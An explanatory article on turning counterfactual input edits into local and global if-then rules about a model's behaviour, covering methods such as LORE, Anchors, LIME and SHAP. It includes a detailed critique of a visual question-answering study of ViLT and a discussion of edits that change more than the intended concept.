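# Building general if-then rules about a model's behaviour from edited inputs

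## What is a rule drawn from an input edit?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a question, into an answer. Often nobody outside the company that built it can see how, and even someone with full access finds learned numbers that mean little to a person. Researchers can instead treat the model as a black box, sending it inputs, recording its outputs and reasoning from the pattern. A simple way to do this is to change one thing in the input and check whether the answer changes. Each changed answer supports an if-then rule about one case, and researchers have developed several ways to merge many such rules into general ones.

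An edit, or perturbation, is a deliberate change to an input. The edited input is called a counterfactual because it is used to test what the model would have answered had something been different. A concept is the human-readable property that the edit targets, such as a colour, an object or a topic. If the edit changes the model's answer, the answer has flipped. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, assume an investigator who can query the model as often as needed, which they consider realistic in a court case or when a company stress-tests a component.

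Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models act as loan officers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed by only one sentence, about the applicant's religious affiliation. Its written reasoning never cited religion. It described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but described the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

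That flip supports a local rule: for this application, if the religious affiliation changes, the decision changes. The rule may not hold for the next applicant, whose income may be so high that no sentence about religion affects the decision. A global rule covers many inputs in a dataset. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, add a semi-local level for explanations of one category or concept. Many rules called "global" are semi-local in practice. For example, a rule about colours applies only to inputs that mention a colour.

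### What a single case cannot show

People usually want general rules to find patterns that no single case reveals. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the religion edit on 2,500 loan applications and found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 applications. If religion made no difference, an imbalance this large would occur less than once in a million tries. One flipped application could not have established this, because flips can go in either direction and the evidence of bias is that more went one way than the other.

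Sometimes finding the pattern also requires outside facts. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) describes the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. The software excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood had the service. A customer who asks why they can't get free delivery sees only a postcode. Someone can detect the discrimination by combining the rule "postcode c, no free delivery" with the fact that postcode c is a minority neighbourhood.

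### Change rules and condition rules

If-then rules about a model come in two forms that are easy to confuse. A change rule has the form "if concept C is changed, the answer changes". A condition rule has the form "if the input has property P, the answer is Y". Condition rules do not refer to edits, although investigators often use edits to find them.

LORE, the method that Guidotti and colleagues propose, produces both kinds of rule. In their example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000, and the model denies it. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate similar artificial applicants, half denied by the model and half accepted, and fits a small decision tree to them. The applicant's path through the tree gives a condition rule that if someone is 25 or under, has no job and asks for more than 5,000, the model denies the loan. Nearby paths with the opposite outcome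 give the changes that would reverse the decision. The applicant would get the loan if they were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or if they worked as a clerk and owned a car. Both kinds of rule come from the tree, so they describe the model only as accurately as the tree reproduces its decisions.

Behind the two forms lie the ideas of necessity and sufficiency. A concept is necessary for an answer if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if adding it produces the answer. Change rules are about necessity and condition rules about sufficiency. A toy model from Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, shows how far apart they can be. It picks an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

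| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

The model answers "mountain" for a climber on a mild day, and any other temperature would change that answer. Mild weather is therefore necessary for "mountain" in this case, but it is not sufficient, because readers and skiers get "cinema" on the same day. On a freezing day, changing a skier to a reader produces "cinema". Reading is sufficient for that answer on freezing days, because readers always get it, but it is not necessary, because changing the reader to a climber still gives "cinema".

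The table also shows that one flip establishes little. When the activity is reading and the weather is freezing, replacing reading with skiing flips the answer, but replacing it with climbing does not. An investigator who tried only skiing might record the false rule "if the activity changes, the answer changes". Amgoud and Cooper call part of an input a "necessary reason" only if replacing it with anything else changes the answer, and this input has none. They prove that nearly all existing methods for finding counterfactuals return something weaker, a particular replacement that changes the answer in the case at hand. Global necessary reasons, which hold in every case with a given answer, are rarer still. In the table, hot weather is one for "beach", but "mountain" and "cinema" have none.

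The vocabulary here is inconsistent. An edit that replaces skiing with reading removes one thing and adds another, so the flip it causes can be described as losing something necessary for the old answer or gaining something sufficient for the new one. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) takes the second view and defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change sufficient to flip the outcome. The flip is the same under either description, but a change rule should state what the edit added as well as what it removed.

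### Coverage, precision, support and fidelity

A rule that covers more than one input can be right about some and wrong about others, and investigators track this with four measures. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about photographs. Ten of the questions mention a colour, and an investigator replaces the colour in each. Six answers flip, including those to all 4 questions that mention red or green but only 2 of the 6 that mention grey or silver.

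Coverage is the share of the dataset where the rule's if-part is true. Support is the share of the dataset where both the if-part and the then-part are true. Precision, which Pedreschi and colleagues call confidence, is support divided by coverage, or the share of cases meeting the if-part where the then-part is also true. For a change rule, precision is the same as the flip rate.

| Rule | Applies to | Flips | Coverage | Support | Precision |
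|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing any colour flips the answer | 10 | 6 | 20% | 12% | 60% |
| Replacing red or green flips the answer | 4 | 4 | 8% | 8% | 100% |
| Replacing grey or silver flips the answer | 6 | 2 | 12% | 4% | 33% |

The broad rule applies to more questions and is wrong about four of them. The narrow rule makes no errors, but it applies to only four questions and misses two of the six flips. Watson and colleagues treat the share of outcomes that a rule accounts for, four in six for the narrow rule, as a statistical kind of necessity and liken it to recall. Precision is the matching measure of sufficiency. This kind of necessity is measured by counting over a dataset, whereas the removal test applies to a single input.

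Which rule is better depends on its use, but Anchors, a widely used method for finding condition rules, chooses between rules by a fixed criterion. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the user sets a minimum precision, and the method looks for the rule with the largest coverage that meets this minimum with high probability. Precision here is the share of varied inputs, among those that satisfy the rule, for which the model keeps its original answer.

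Fidelity measures how often a set of rules gives the same answer as the model, so the rules must make a prediction for every case. The pair "replacing red or green flips the answer; replacing any other colour does not" matches the model on 8 of the 10 edited questions, so its fidelity is 80%, against 60% for the broad rule. Someone could also count the 40 questions without a colour as cases where the rules correctly predict no flip, and report 96%. Those extra cases raise the figure without adding any information about the model, so a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs were counted.

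Flip rates in language models can be far lower than in the colour example. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) gave 11 models short case descriptions in a base version and a swapped version and recorded whether the decision flipped. Swaps that tested for authority bias flipped 5.8% of decisions on average, those for framing 5.0% and those for demographic bias 2.2%. The change rule "if the demographic detail changes, the decision changes" is therefore wrong about 98 times in 100. It may still reflect a real tendency, and in hiring or lending a 2% tendency affects many people. But rates this small need to be compared with the baseline flip rate, the share of answers that change when someone reruns the same input or rewords it harmlessly. The study kept temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, at 0.1 or below, which reduces that noise but may not remove it. The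 3.7-point religion effect also describes rates across many applicants and is a poor predictor of the decision for any one of them.

### Scores instead of rules

Several rule-building methods start from feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input mattered to the answer. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known version, LIME. For a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The formula's weights are the scores. For an image, LIME greys out patches instead. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP adds the parts of the input one at a time, notes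 how far each moves the model's expected output, and averages over every possible order. A base value plus the scores of all the parts then equals the model's output exactly.

Scores can reveal a flaw that affects a whole dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave weight to the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

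A high score is not a change rule, though, so someone who turns scores into rules still has to make the edits and see which ones flip the answer. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with three yes-or-no features that answers "yes" when 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ is at least 0.5. With all three features present, the sum is 0.6. Removing *x*₁ lowers it to 0.2 and flips the answer. Removing either *x*₂ or *x*₃ leaves 0.5 and doesn't flip the answer, but removing both does. If an absent feature counts as zero, averaging over the six possible orders gives scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. So *x*₂ has a positive score even though no edit to *x*₂ alone can change this answer. Single edits also miss any two concepts that can stand in for each other, as *x*₂ and *x*₃ do here. On two standard datasets about income and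 credit, Mothilal and colleagues found more counterfactuals by changing everything except the three top-scoring features than by changing any of those three.

### The local-first proposal

In 2018 Pedreschi and colleagues proposed a research programme they called local-first, which would explain every case separately and then combine the explanations into a global one. The older approach fitted one readable model, such as a decision tree, to the black box's behaviour over the whole dataset, and the result tended to be either too crude or too large to read. Local-first rests on three assumptions. The first is that explanations should take the form of logical rules. The second is that the boundary between one answer and another is probably simple near any particular input, though it may be arbitrarily complicated overall. The third is that similar inputs probably have similar explanations,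 which can be combined into more general ones.

For each training example, the investigator queries the model on a set of nearby inputs and derives a local rule. The investigator then replaces the two most similar rules with one rule that covers both, and repeats this until a single rule remains. The mergers form a tree, which the investigator cuts at the level with the best balance between fidelity and number of rules. In a first trial on data about more than 10,000 criminal defendants, which the team called preliminary, they reduced about 600 local rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity. *CFIRE* (2025) still describes building global rule sets in these two stages, as extraction followed by composition.

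The case for local simplicity rests partly on an argument that assumes the model does not overfit, that is, memorise its data. If complicated boundaries surrounded every training example, the model would be overfitting. Such boundaries therefore can't surround every example, but they could still surround many of them. There is also some experimental support. Guidotti and colleagues compared fitting a new tree for each case with fitting a single tree for all cases. On German credit data, the local trees scored 0.99 for fidelity and the single tree 0.57, but these scores were measured on the same inputs that the trees were fitted to. For the case being explained, the local trees gave the model's decision 92.5% of the time and the single tree 88%.

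In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption of local simplicity on theoretical grounds. They count a local explanation as informative only if, for someone who already knows the model's answer, it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this definition, counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if there is a limit on how fast its output can change. Anchors are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. The proofs concern one explanation at one point in tabular data, so they do not rule out a method that gathers flips from thousands of inputs. But they do mean that an investigator has to establish local simplicity separately, for instance by checking that an explanation holds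 throughout a neighbourhood. A merged rule likewise needs testing on inputs that were not used to build it.

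## How did changed answers become rules in a visual question-answering study?

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it and returns a short answer. In *Knowledge-Based Counterfactual Queries for Visual Question Answering*, Stoikou, Lymperaiou and Stamou (2023) edited the question, left the photograph alone and recorded whether the answer changed. Each changed answer gave them a local change rule. They then looked for patterns across many questions and stated those patterns as global rules.

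The researchers treated the model, ViLT, as a black box. It has about 87 million parameters, according to *ViLT* (2021), and is far weaker than current vision-language models. This form of explanation took shape in the study, but the rules it produced are not evidence about current models.

Stoikou and colleagues describe ViLT as writing its answers freely, but on VQA-v2, one of the study's two datasets, ViLT's developers made it choose from a fixed list of 3,129 answers. The developers also trained it on the VQA-v2 training and validation questions, so it may have seen some of the original questions with their answers. That would give the original wording an advantage over any edit.

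### The edits

The researchers took most replacement words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For verbs and adjectives, they took synonyms. For nouns, they took a broader term (a hypernym), a narrower term (a hyponym) or a sibling, which is another noun directly under the same broader term. Carrot and radish are siblings because WordNet puts both under "plant root".

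They took named colours from Matplotlib, a plotting library, and ranked them by the distance between their red, green and blue values. Violet is close to orchid (a distance of 6.16) and far from deep sky blue (207.88). They swapped each colour for a near one and for a distant one, first using common colours that occur in the datasets and then uncommon ones that don't. The last edit deleted a random noun.

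| Edit | "Do you see the white small dog?" becomes | Accuracy on VQA-v2 | Accuracy on Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb synonym | Do you *watch* the white small dog? | 76.8% → 64.1% | 52.3% → 44.4% |
| Adjective synonym | Do you see the white *tiny* dog? | 75.1% → 56.9% | 47.0% → 37.4% |
| Broader noun | Do you see the white small *canine*? | 75.2% → 60.8% | 54.6% → 41.5% |
| Narrower noun | Do you see the white small *labrador*? | 75.1% → 56.3% | 53.5% → 36.1% |
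| Sibling noun | Do you see the white small *wolf*? | 76.9% → 54.0% | 54.0% → 33.4% |
| Near colour, common | Do you see the *beige* small dog? | 70.0% → 48.3% | 47.5% → 30.9% |
| Distant colour, common | Do you see the *black* small dog? | 69.6% → 45.8% | 46.9% → 29.0% |
| Distant colour, uncommon | (no example) | 69.6% → 43.6% | 46.9% → 22.4% |
| Deleted noun | Do you see the white small? | 76.9% → 59.1% | 53.9% → 36.5% |

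The starting figures differ because each edit applies only to questions that contain a suitable word.

### What the falls in accuracy measure

Stoikou and colleagues report reductions relative to the starting accuracy. For sibling nouns on VQA-v2, accuracy fell by 22.9 percentage points from 76.9%, which they report as a 29.8% reduction. On Visual Genome, the same edit lowered accuracy by fewer points, 20.6, but they report a larger reduction, 38.1%, because accuracy started lower. For distant common colours on VQA-v2, they report the 23.8-point fall as a 34.2% reduction.

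Two of the printed results look like errors. The paper reports a 20.6% reduction for adjective synonyms on VQA-v2, but the printed accuracies give 24.2%. The near-colour accuracies are also identical for common and uncommon colours on both datasets, which would be very unlikely if the two versions used different words.

A larger problem is that the researchers appear to have marked the edited questions against the original answers. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog and the question is "Is the dog brown?" If an edit changes "brown" to "blue", the right answer changes from "yes" to "no", and a model that correctly says "no" loses a mark. Even a perfect model would lose accuracy. Stoikou and colleagues expected the answer to change after most distant-colour swaps and said that a model which kept its answer would be ignoring colour. By that standard, a large fall in accuracy is partly a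 good sign, but they also treat the falls in general as possible evidence of bias.

The synonym edits are easier to interpret, because a true synonym doesn't change the right answer. They lowered the score on VQA-v2 by 12.7 points for verbs and 18.2 for adjectives. The colour edits are harder to explain. Swapping in a near colour lowered the score by 21.7 points, almost as much as the 23.8 for a distant colour, though near colours should usually have mattered much less. Either the near swaps often changed the right answer too, as white to beige might, or ViLT reacted to almost any change of colour word.

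Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, had already avoided the marking problem. They used GQA, a dataset that lists the objects in each photograph, their properties and their positions. When they changed "Is there a fence near the puddle?" to ask about a wall, they checked the list, found no wall and set the new right answer to "no". They did not use replacements that would have made a question unanswerable. People scored 76.6% on the original questions and 72.3% on the edited ones. The model LXMERT fell from 83.9% to 67.2%, and MAC fell from 64.9% to 51.5%. So some models of that period did handle edited questions badly, even with a corrected answer key. It is unknown how much of ViLT's fall has the same cause.

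Accuracy is also a poor substitute for a flip rate, because it stays the same when one answer goes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, or when one wrong answer replaces another. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording questions about pathology slides had no detectable effect on models' accuracy but changed 8–23% of their answers. ViLT's 22.9-point fall in accuracy for sibling nouns means that at least 22.9% of its answers flipped. The real rate could be much higher, but Stoikou and colleagues do not report it.

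### The global rules

To find rules, the researchers switched from checking ViLT's answers against the correct ones to comparing its answers before and after each edit, whether or not the original answer was correct. The table gives their main rules with the example behind each. A slash separates the original word or answer from the new one.

| Edit | Rule | Example | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
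| Distant colour | Replacing grey or silver leaves the answer unchanged | What is surrounding the silver/black/navy fire hydrant? *posts/posts/posts* | Bias |
| Distant colour | Replacing red or green changes it | How many glasses have red/gold/darkturquoise wine? *6/0/0* | Understanding |
| Near colour | Replacing grey or purple leaves it unchanged | What organization's logo is on the purple/blue/plum banner? *olympics/olympics/olympics* | Robustness |
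| Near colour | Replacing green changes it | What is being held green/forestgreen/olive? *light/bus/bag* | Confusion |
| Adjective synonym | If adjective and noun form a set phrase, it changes | Is this a hot/raging dog? *yes/no* | Understanding |
| Adjective synonym | If the synonym doesn't suit the sentence, it changes | Of what meal is this kind of food typical/distinctive? *lunch/hot dog* | Understanding |
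| Adjective synonym | If the adjective has several meanings, it stays | How delicious/delightful does this look? *very/not very* | Understanding |
| Adjective synonym | For words about size, it stays | Is this a small/little town? *yes/yes* | Robustness |
| Adjective synonym | For rare synonyms, it changes | Does the man look happy/felicitous? *no/yes* | Weak vocabulary |
| Verb synonym | If the verb has several meanings, it changes | What says/state STAPLES? *nothing/New York* | Weakness |
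| Verb synonym | Replacing "see" wrongly changes it | Do you see/understand any motorcycle helmets? *no/yes* | Bias |
| Verb synonym | For common verbs, it stays | Are the walls done/made in a summery color? *yes/yes* | Robustness |
| Verb synonym | If the verb has a matching noun, it stays | What kind of birds are pictured/visualized? *parrots/parrots* | Robustness |
| Broader noun | For living things, it stays | Where is the cat/feline? *bed/bed* | Robustness |
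| Broader noun | For clothing, it wrongly changes | Are all the players wearing black shirts/garment? *no/yes* | Confusion |
| Broader noun | For very broad terms, it wrongly changes | Are there multiple vegetables on the plate/base? *yes/no* | Weakness |
| Narrower noun | For living things, ViLT responds properly | Are the animals/acrodont eating? *yes/yes* | Understanding |
| Narrower noun | For clothing, ViLT adapts its answer | Are all the players wearing black shirts/camise? *no/yes* | Skill |
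| Narrower noun | For transport, ViLT fails to adapt | What are objects behind the motorcycles/minibike? *sign/sign* | Bias |
| Sibling noun | ViLT does not tell rooms apart | Is the bathroom/workroom organized? *yes/yes* | Weakness |
| Sibling noun | ViLT does not tell vehicles apart | What bird is on the man's bike/truck? *parrot/parrot* | Confusion |
| Sibling noun | For animals, ViLT answers from general knowledge | What color is the horse/zebra? *brown/black and white* | Ignores the image |
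| Sibling noun | ViLT tells body parts apart | What is she wearing on her head/throat? *helmet/nothing* | Understanding |
| Sibling noun | If the meanings are far apart, it changes | Are those kites in the air/water? *yes/no* | Understanding |
| Deleted noun | For a missing noun's colour, ViLT gives the main colour in the image | What color is the bathroom? *yellow/white* | Justified |
| Deleted noun | For a missing noun's location, ViLT gives the main object | Where are the cakes? *table/table* | Expected |
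| Deleted noun | Deleting words such as "man", "room" or "image" leaves it unchanged | How many animals are in this photo? *2/2* | Justified |

One example contradicts the rule it is meant to illustrate. Under that rule, ViLT keeps its answer when an unsuitable synonym replaces an adjective with several meanings, but the example changes "very" to "not very". According to other rules, ViLT keeps its answer when silver is replaced by a distant colour but changes it when silver is replaced by an uncommon near colour. This is puzzling, and may be noise, because a model that responded to colour would do the opposite.

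### When is a flip an error?

Two of the clothing rules come from the same question. ViLT answered "no" when asked whether all the players were wearing black shirts. Its answer changed to "yes" when Stoikou and colleagues replaced "shirts" with the broader term "garment" or with "camise", a kind of loose shirt. They attributed the first change to confusion and the second to skill.

Logic suggests nearly the reverse. If the players are wearing black shorts and white shirts, the right answer is "no" for shirts and "yes" for garments, so the first flip could be correct. But a camise is a shirt, so if all the players were wearing black camises, the right answer to the original question would also have been "yes". At least one of ViLT's answers to those two questions must be wrong.

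This kind of check does not require anyone to know the right answer. Software engineers call it metamorphic testing, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces it to a 1998 proposal. The tester specifies how two outputs should relate when the input changes in a certain way, then looks for pairs that break the relation. *CARETS* (Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan, 2022) applies this to questions about images. A "yes" should stay "yes" when a noun in the question is replaced with a broader one, since someone who sees a green jacket also sees green clothes, and a "no" should stay "no" when the noun is replaced with a narrower one. *CARETS* leaves out the other two combinations because the answer to the new question could correctly be either "yes" or "no".

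Fixing the relations in advance made it possible to measure each kind of edit separately. LXMERT kept its answer 80% of the time when the noun became broader and 87% when it became narrower. The figures were 61% and 80% for another model, MMBT, and 91% and 96% for people. Answers changed more often with broader nouns, which roughly fits Stoikou and colleagues' clothing rule, but these figures come from pairs where a changed answer had to be an error.

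When a relation fails, that doesn't show which answer is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that in about 11% of its test groups the relation failed even though the original answer was right, so the answer to the edited input was probably wrong. In the camise case, someone would have to look at the photograph to tell which answer is wrong.

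Some edits don't preserve the relation they are meant to test. WordNet links "see" to "understand" because "I see" can mean "I understand", but "Do you understand any motorcycle helmets?" is not a sensible question, so the flip from "no" to "yes" can't show that ViLT depends on the word "see". Stoikou and colleagues acknowledge that the best synonym in WordNet may not suit the sentence, but they keep the rule. They also judge similar misfits differently. When "distinctive" replaced "typical" and the answer changed, they credited ViLT with noticing that the word didn't fit. For "delightful", they credited it with not being fooled, on the grounds that the answer had stayed the same. If both outcomes count as understanding, no result could have counted against ViLT.

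### Questions about things that are not there

Colour and noun swaps often produce a question about something the photograph doesn't contain. The photographs presumably showed no navy fire hydrant and no truck with a parrot on it. *MMOOC* (2026) calls these false-premise questions and treats "I can't answer" as the correct reply. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) marks an answer wrong if it treats an absent object as present. By either standard, "posts" and "parrot" are errors, and Stoikou and colleagues agree that "nothing" would have been better. ViLT could answer "nothing", as it did for the woman's throat, but it couldn't explain what was wrong with a question.

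The same problem affects rules that attribute understanding to ViLT. WordNet's narrower term for "animals" was "acrodont", an animal with teeth fused to the ridge of its jaw. Unless the photograph showed certain lizards, ViLT's "yes" was about animals that weren't in it.

False premises could also explain the main colour rules. The example for red asks how many glasses have red wine. If "red" is changed to "gold", the question still has a right answer, zero. The example for silver asks what surrounds the silver hydrant. If "silver" is changed to "navy", the question has no right answer, though "posts" is a helpful guess. The difference between the two colours could therefore come from comparing a counting question with a "what" question. To separate the effect of colour from that of question type, someone would have to swap red and silver in questions of the same type.

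### Rules without counts

Stoikou and colleagues say that they extracted the rules qualitatively, by looking at the cases where the answer changed and then generalising. They do not report how many edits they tested for any rule or how often those edits changed the answer, so the rule about grey and silver could rest on five questions or five hundred. Looking mainly at changed answers also leaves out the cases where the answer stayed the same, which are needed to calculate a rule's precision. Methods already existed for merging word replacements into rules with counts.

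Bitton and colleagues' results suggest that a few examples can be very misleading. With one edited version of each question, LXMERT got both the original and the edited version right 63.4% of the time. With up to five edited versions, it got the whole set right only 46.1% of the time. Its accuracy on individual edited questions hardly changed, so the later edits were no harder, and LXMERT just had more chances to get one wrong.

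The study also has no baseline for how often answers change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. The verb and adjective synonyms come closest to such rewordings, but many of them changed the meaning. Later work on newer models shows that this baseline can be high. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) had a language model write ten equivalent versions of each question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every version for only 67% of the items. It said "yes" when asked "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" and "no" when asked whether the image showed two. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so the wording alone caused the change.

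Baselines vary considerably with the model and the kind of rewording. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), which tested eight ways of asking an object's colour, three models gave the same answer as they had to the plainest version about 94% of the time, while the larger InternVL-26B did so only 80% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested nine models on chest X-rays. Flip rates were 6–8% for synonyms such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", but 25–35% for changes such as "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" A 10% flip rate for a colour edit could therefore be an effect of colour or just the usual effect of new wording.

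An unchanged answer can mislead too. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank grey images and found that MedGemma-27B, the steadiest of three models in that test, still gave its original answer 85% of the time. Some of its steadiness may come from not using the image much. If ViLT answered "olympics" to any question about an organisation's logo, it would also look robust to changes in the colour of the banner. Asking the same question with a blank image would test for this, and for whether ViLT called the zebra black and white from general knowledge.

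### Similar edits on newer models

Several recent studies repeat parts of the procedure with better controls. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), Qin, Varghese and colleagues replaced nouns in GQA questions with broader WordNet terms and gave the models a written description of each scene instead of the photograph. They removed terms that were too abstract and discarded 19 of 32 question types because swapping nouns in them could create a false premise. A model got credit only if it also said "no" to four versions of the question about things absent from the scene, so it could not succeed by always saying "yes". In six of seven pairs, the model trained on images as well as text did better than the text-only model it was built from. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025), which used actual images, found that newer models still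 give inconsistent answers across broader and narrower categories.

Lee (2025) comes closest to repeating the work on colours and objects, in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*. Lee tested nine models that score how well a caption fits an image, comparing harmless paraphrases with swaps of the object, colour or number. Some models responded well to both, but SigLIP and SigLIP2 sometimes scored a caption with the wrong object or colour above the human-written one. Unusual colour words probably remain a weak point. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that newer models mostly use 21 common colour terms when they name colours themselves. "Darkturquoise", a Matplotlib label that runs two words together, may change an answer because the word is unusual rather than because of the colour it names.

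None of these studies goes on to state global change rules about concepts, so whether ViLT's rules hold for any newer model is untested.

### What each edit's record should contain

Stoikou and colleagues could have made their rules checkable by keeping a record of each edit, with the photograph, both versions of the question and both answers. They could also have recorded whether the new question makes sense, whether its premise is true of the photograph, and whether the right answer should change. Someone should decide whether the right answer should change before seeing the model's answers, because otherwise either a changed or an unchanged answer could be taken as evidence of skill. The baselines would be the model's answers to a rewording that keeps the question's meaning and to a blank image.

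Six of the published examples show what difference this makes:

| Edit | What should happen | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| shirts → garment | "No" may stay or become "yes" | no → yes | Undecided without the photograph |
| shirts → camise | "No" must stay | no → yes | At least one answer is wrong |
| happy → felicitous | The answer must stay | no → yes | At least one answer is wrong |
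| see → understand | Nothing, as the question makes no sense | no → yes | Discard |
| red → gold wine | The count should become the number of glasses of gold wine | 6 → 0 | Right if there are none |
| silver → navy hydrant | ViLT should reject the premise if there is no navy hydrant | posts → posts | Wrong if there is none |

With enough records, an investigator could sort the edits behind each rule into four groups, according to whether the answer should have changed and whether it did. To support the claim that ViLT ignores grey and silver, the investigator would need many cases where the answer should have changed but stayed the same. Answers would also have to change less often after edits involving grey and silver than after edits involving red and green in questions of the same type. The number of records needed is a statistical question, but anyone with the file could recount the cases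 and reject any rule that failed these tests.

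## How can an edit change one concept and nothing else?

Many of ViLT's flips were hard to interpret because the edits changed more in the question than the intended concept. A flip supports a rule about concept C only if the edit changed C and little else. Any other change is an off-target change, and if it caused the flip, the rule is wrong about the cause.

Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, describes a hiring study that came close to changing only one concept. Researchers sent university faculty résumés for a job as laboratory manager that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer. Faculty favoured the man, and nothing else on the page could explain the gap. Most concepts can't be changed by swapping one word. Making a letter more polite, for example, requires rewording it, which changes other things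 too.

Even a one-word swap can change more than the intended concept. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that an investigator knows exactly which words changed but not everything the new words suggest to the model. An investigator can also make a patient in a medical case female in several ways, such as changing the pronouns or adding "gender: female", and each may affect the answer differently, so "the effect of gender" is not a single quantity. The investigator can specify one wording narrowly, show that the effect is the same across many wordings, or report an average over the wordings used.

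It also isn't obvious what "nothing else" should cover. If an applicant had trained as a doctor instead of a teacher, their work history would be different too. Changing only the degree tests its direct effect, but produces a CV that few real people have. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead specify which concepts influence which, change one, update everything that depends on it and have a language model write the new text. Both approaches are legitimate, but they can support different rules about the same concept.

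### Ways of making the edit

| Method | What it holds fixed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delete words or mask part of an image | Everything outside the gap | The gap makes the input look odd |
| Swap one word | Every other word | The new word may not suit the sentence, or may suggest other things |
| Paraphrase | The meaning, if done well | It can change only how something is said |
| Restyle one region of an image | Every pixel outside the region | It changes surface appearance only, and software must find the right region |
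| Generate a new image | Whatever the generator happens to reproduce | It may redraw the background or lighting |
| Rewrite with a language model | Whatever the model leaves alone | It may change tone, length, grammar or facts |

The methods near the top of the table give tight control but handle few concepts. Deleting a word, or swapping it for a WordNet neighbour as Stoikou and colleagues did, works only if that word expresses the concept. For images, *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) used one program to find every pixel that belonged to a concept such as "road" and another to give those pixels a new texture such as snow. This method can give a car's wheels a wooden texture, but it can't remove them.

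Generators and language models can change almost anything, so the difficulty is limiting them to the intended concept. One approach is to generate several versions of each edit and keep the best. *RePair* (2026), which creates training examples for search systems, does this using a language model to edit text and a diffusion model to edit images.

Another approach is to give the model making the edit strict instructions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) prompts a language model to edit only the clause that states the concept and to add no new facts. This works because most facts in that dataset have their own clause, such as "Person 1 is Asian." Ordinary writing rarely separates facts this way. *VoirDire* (2026) sets limits on length and on how many words the two versions must share, and adjusts them to the type of edit, since an edit meant to shorten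 a text can't preserve its length.

### How an off-target change produces a false rule

Suppose a model gives medical advice, and an investigator wants to know whether the patient's sex affects that advice. The original message is "My husband's chest has kinda hurt since yesterday", and the model advises rest. The investigator asks a language model to rewrite the message so that the patient is a woman. It returns "My wife has been experiencing persistent chest pain since yesterday", and the advice changes to "see a doctor".

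The investigator might record the rule "if the patient's sex changes, the advice changes". But the rewrite made three other changes. The tone went from casual to clinical, the message grew from eight words to ten, and a vague ache became persistent pain. Two more versions would separate sex from the rest:

| Message | Patient | Wording | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| My husband's chest has kinda hurt since yesterday | Man | Casual | Rest |
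| My wife has been experiencing persistent chest pain since yesterday | Woman | Clinical | See a doctor |
| My wife's chest has kinda hurt since yesterday | Woman | Casual | Rest |
| My husband has been experiencing persistent chest pain since yesterday | Man | Clinical | See a doctor |

In this invented case the advice follows the wording and ignores the patient's sex. The third message alone would have exposed the false rule.

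More data would not have helped, because if the language model makes every message more clinical, each new case adds another flip supporting the same false rule. Merging many local rules tends to average out random errors, but not an error that the editing method repeats every time.

### How much do language models change?

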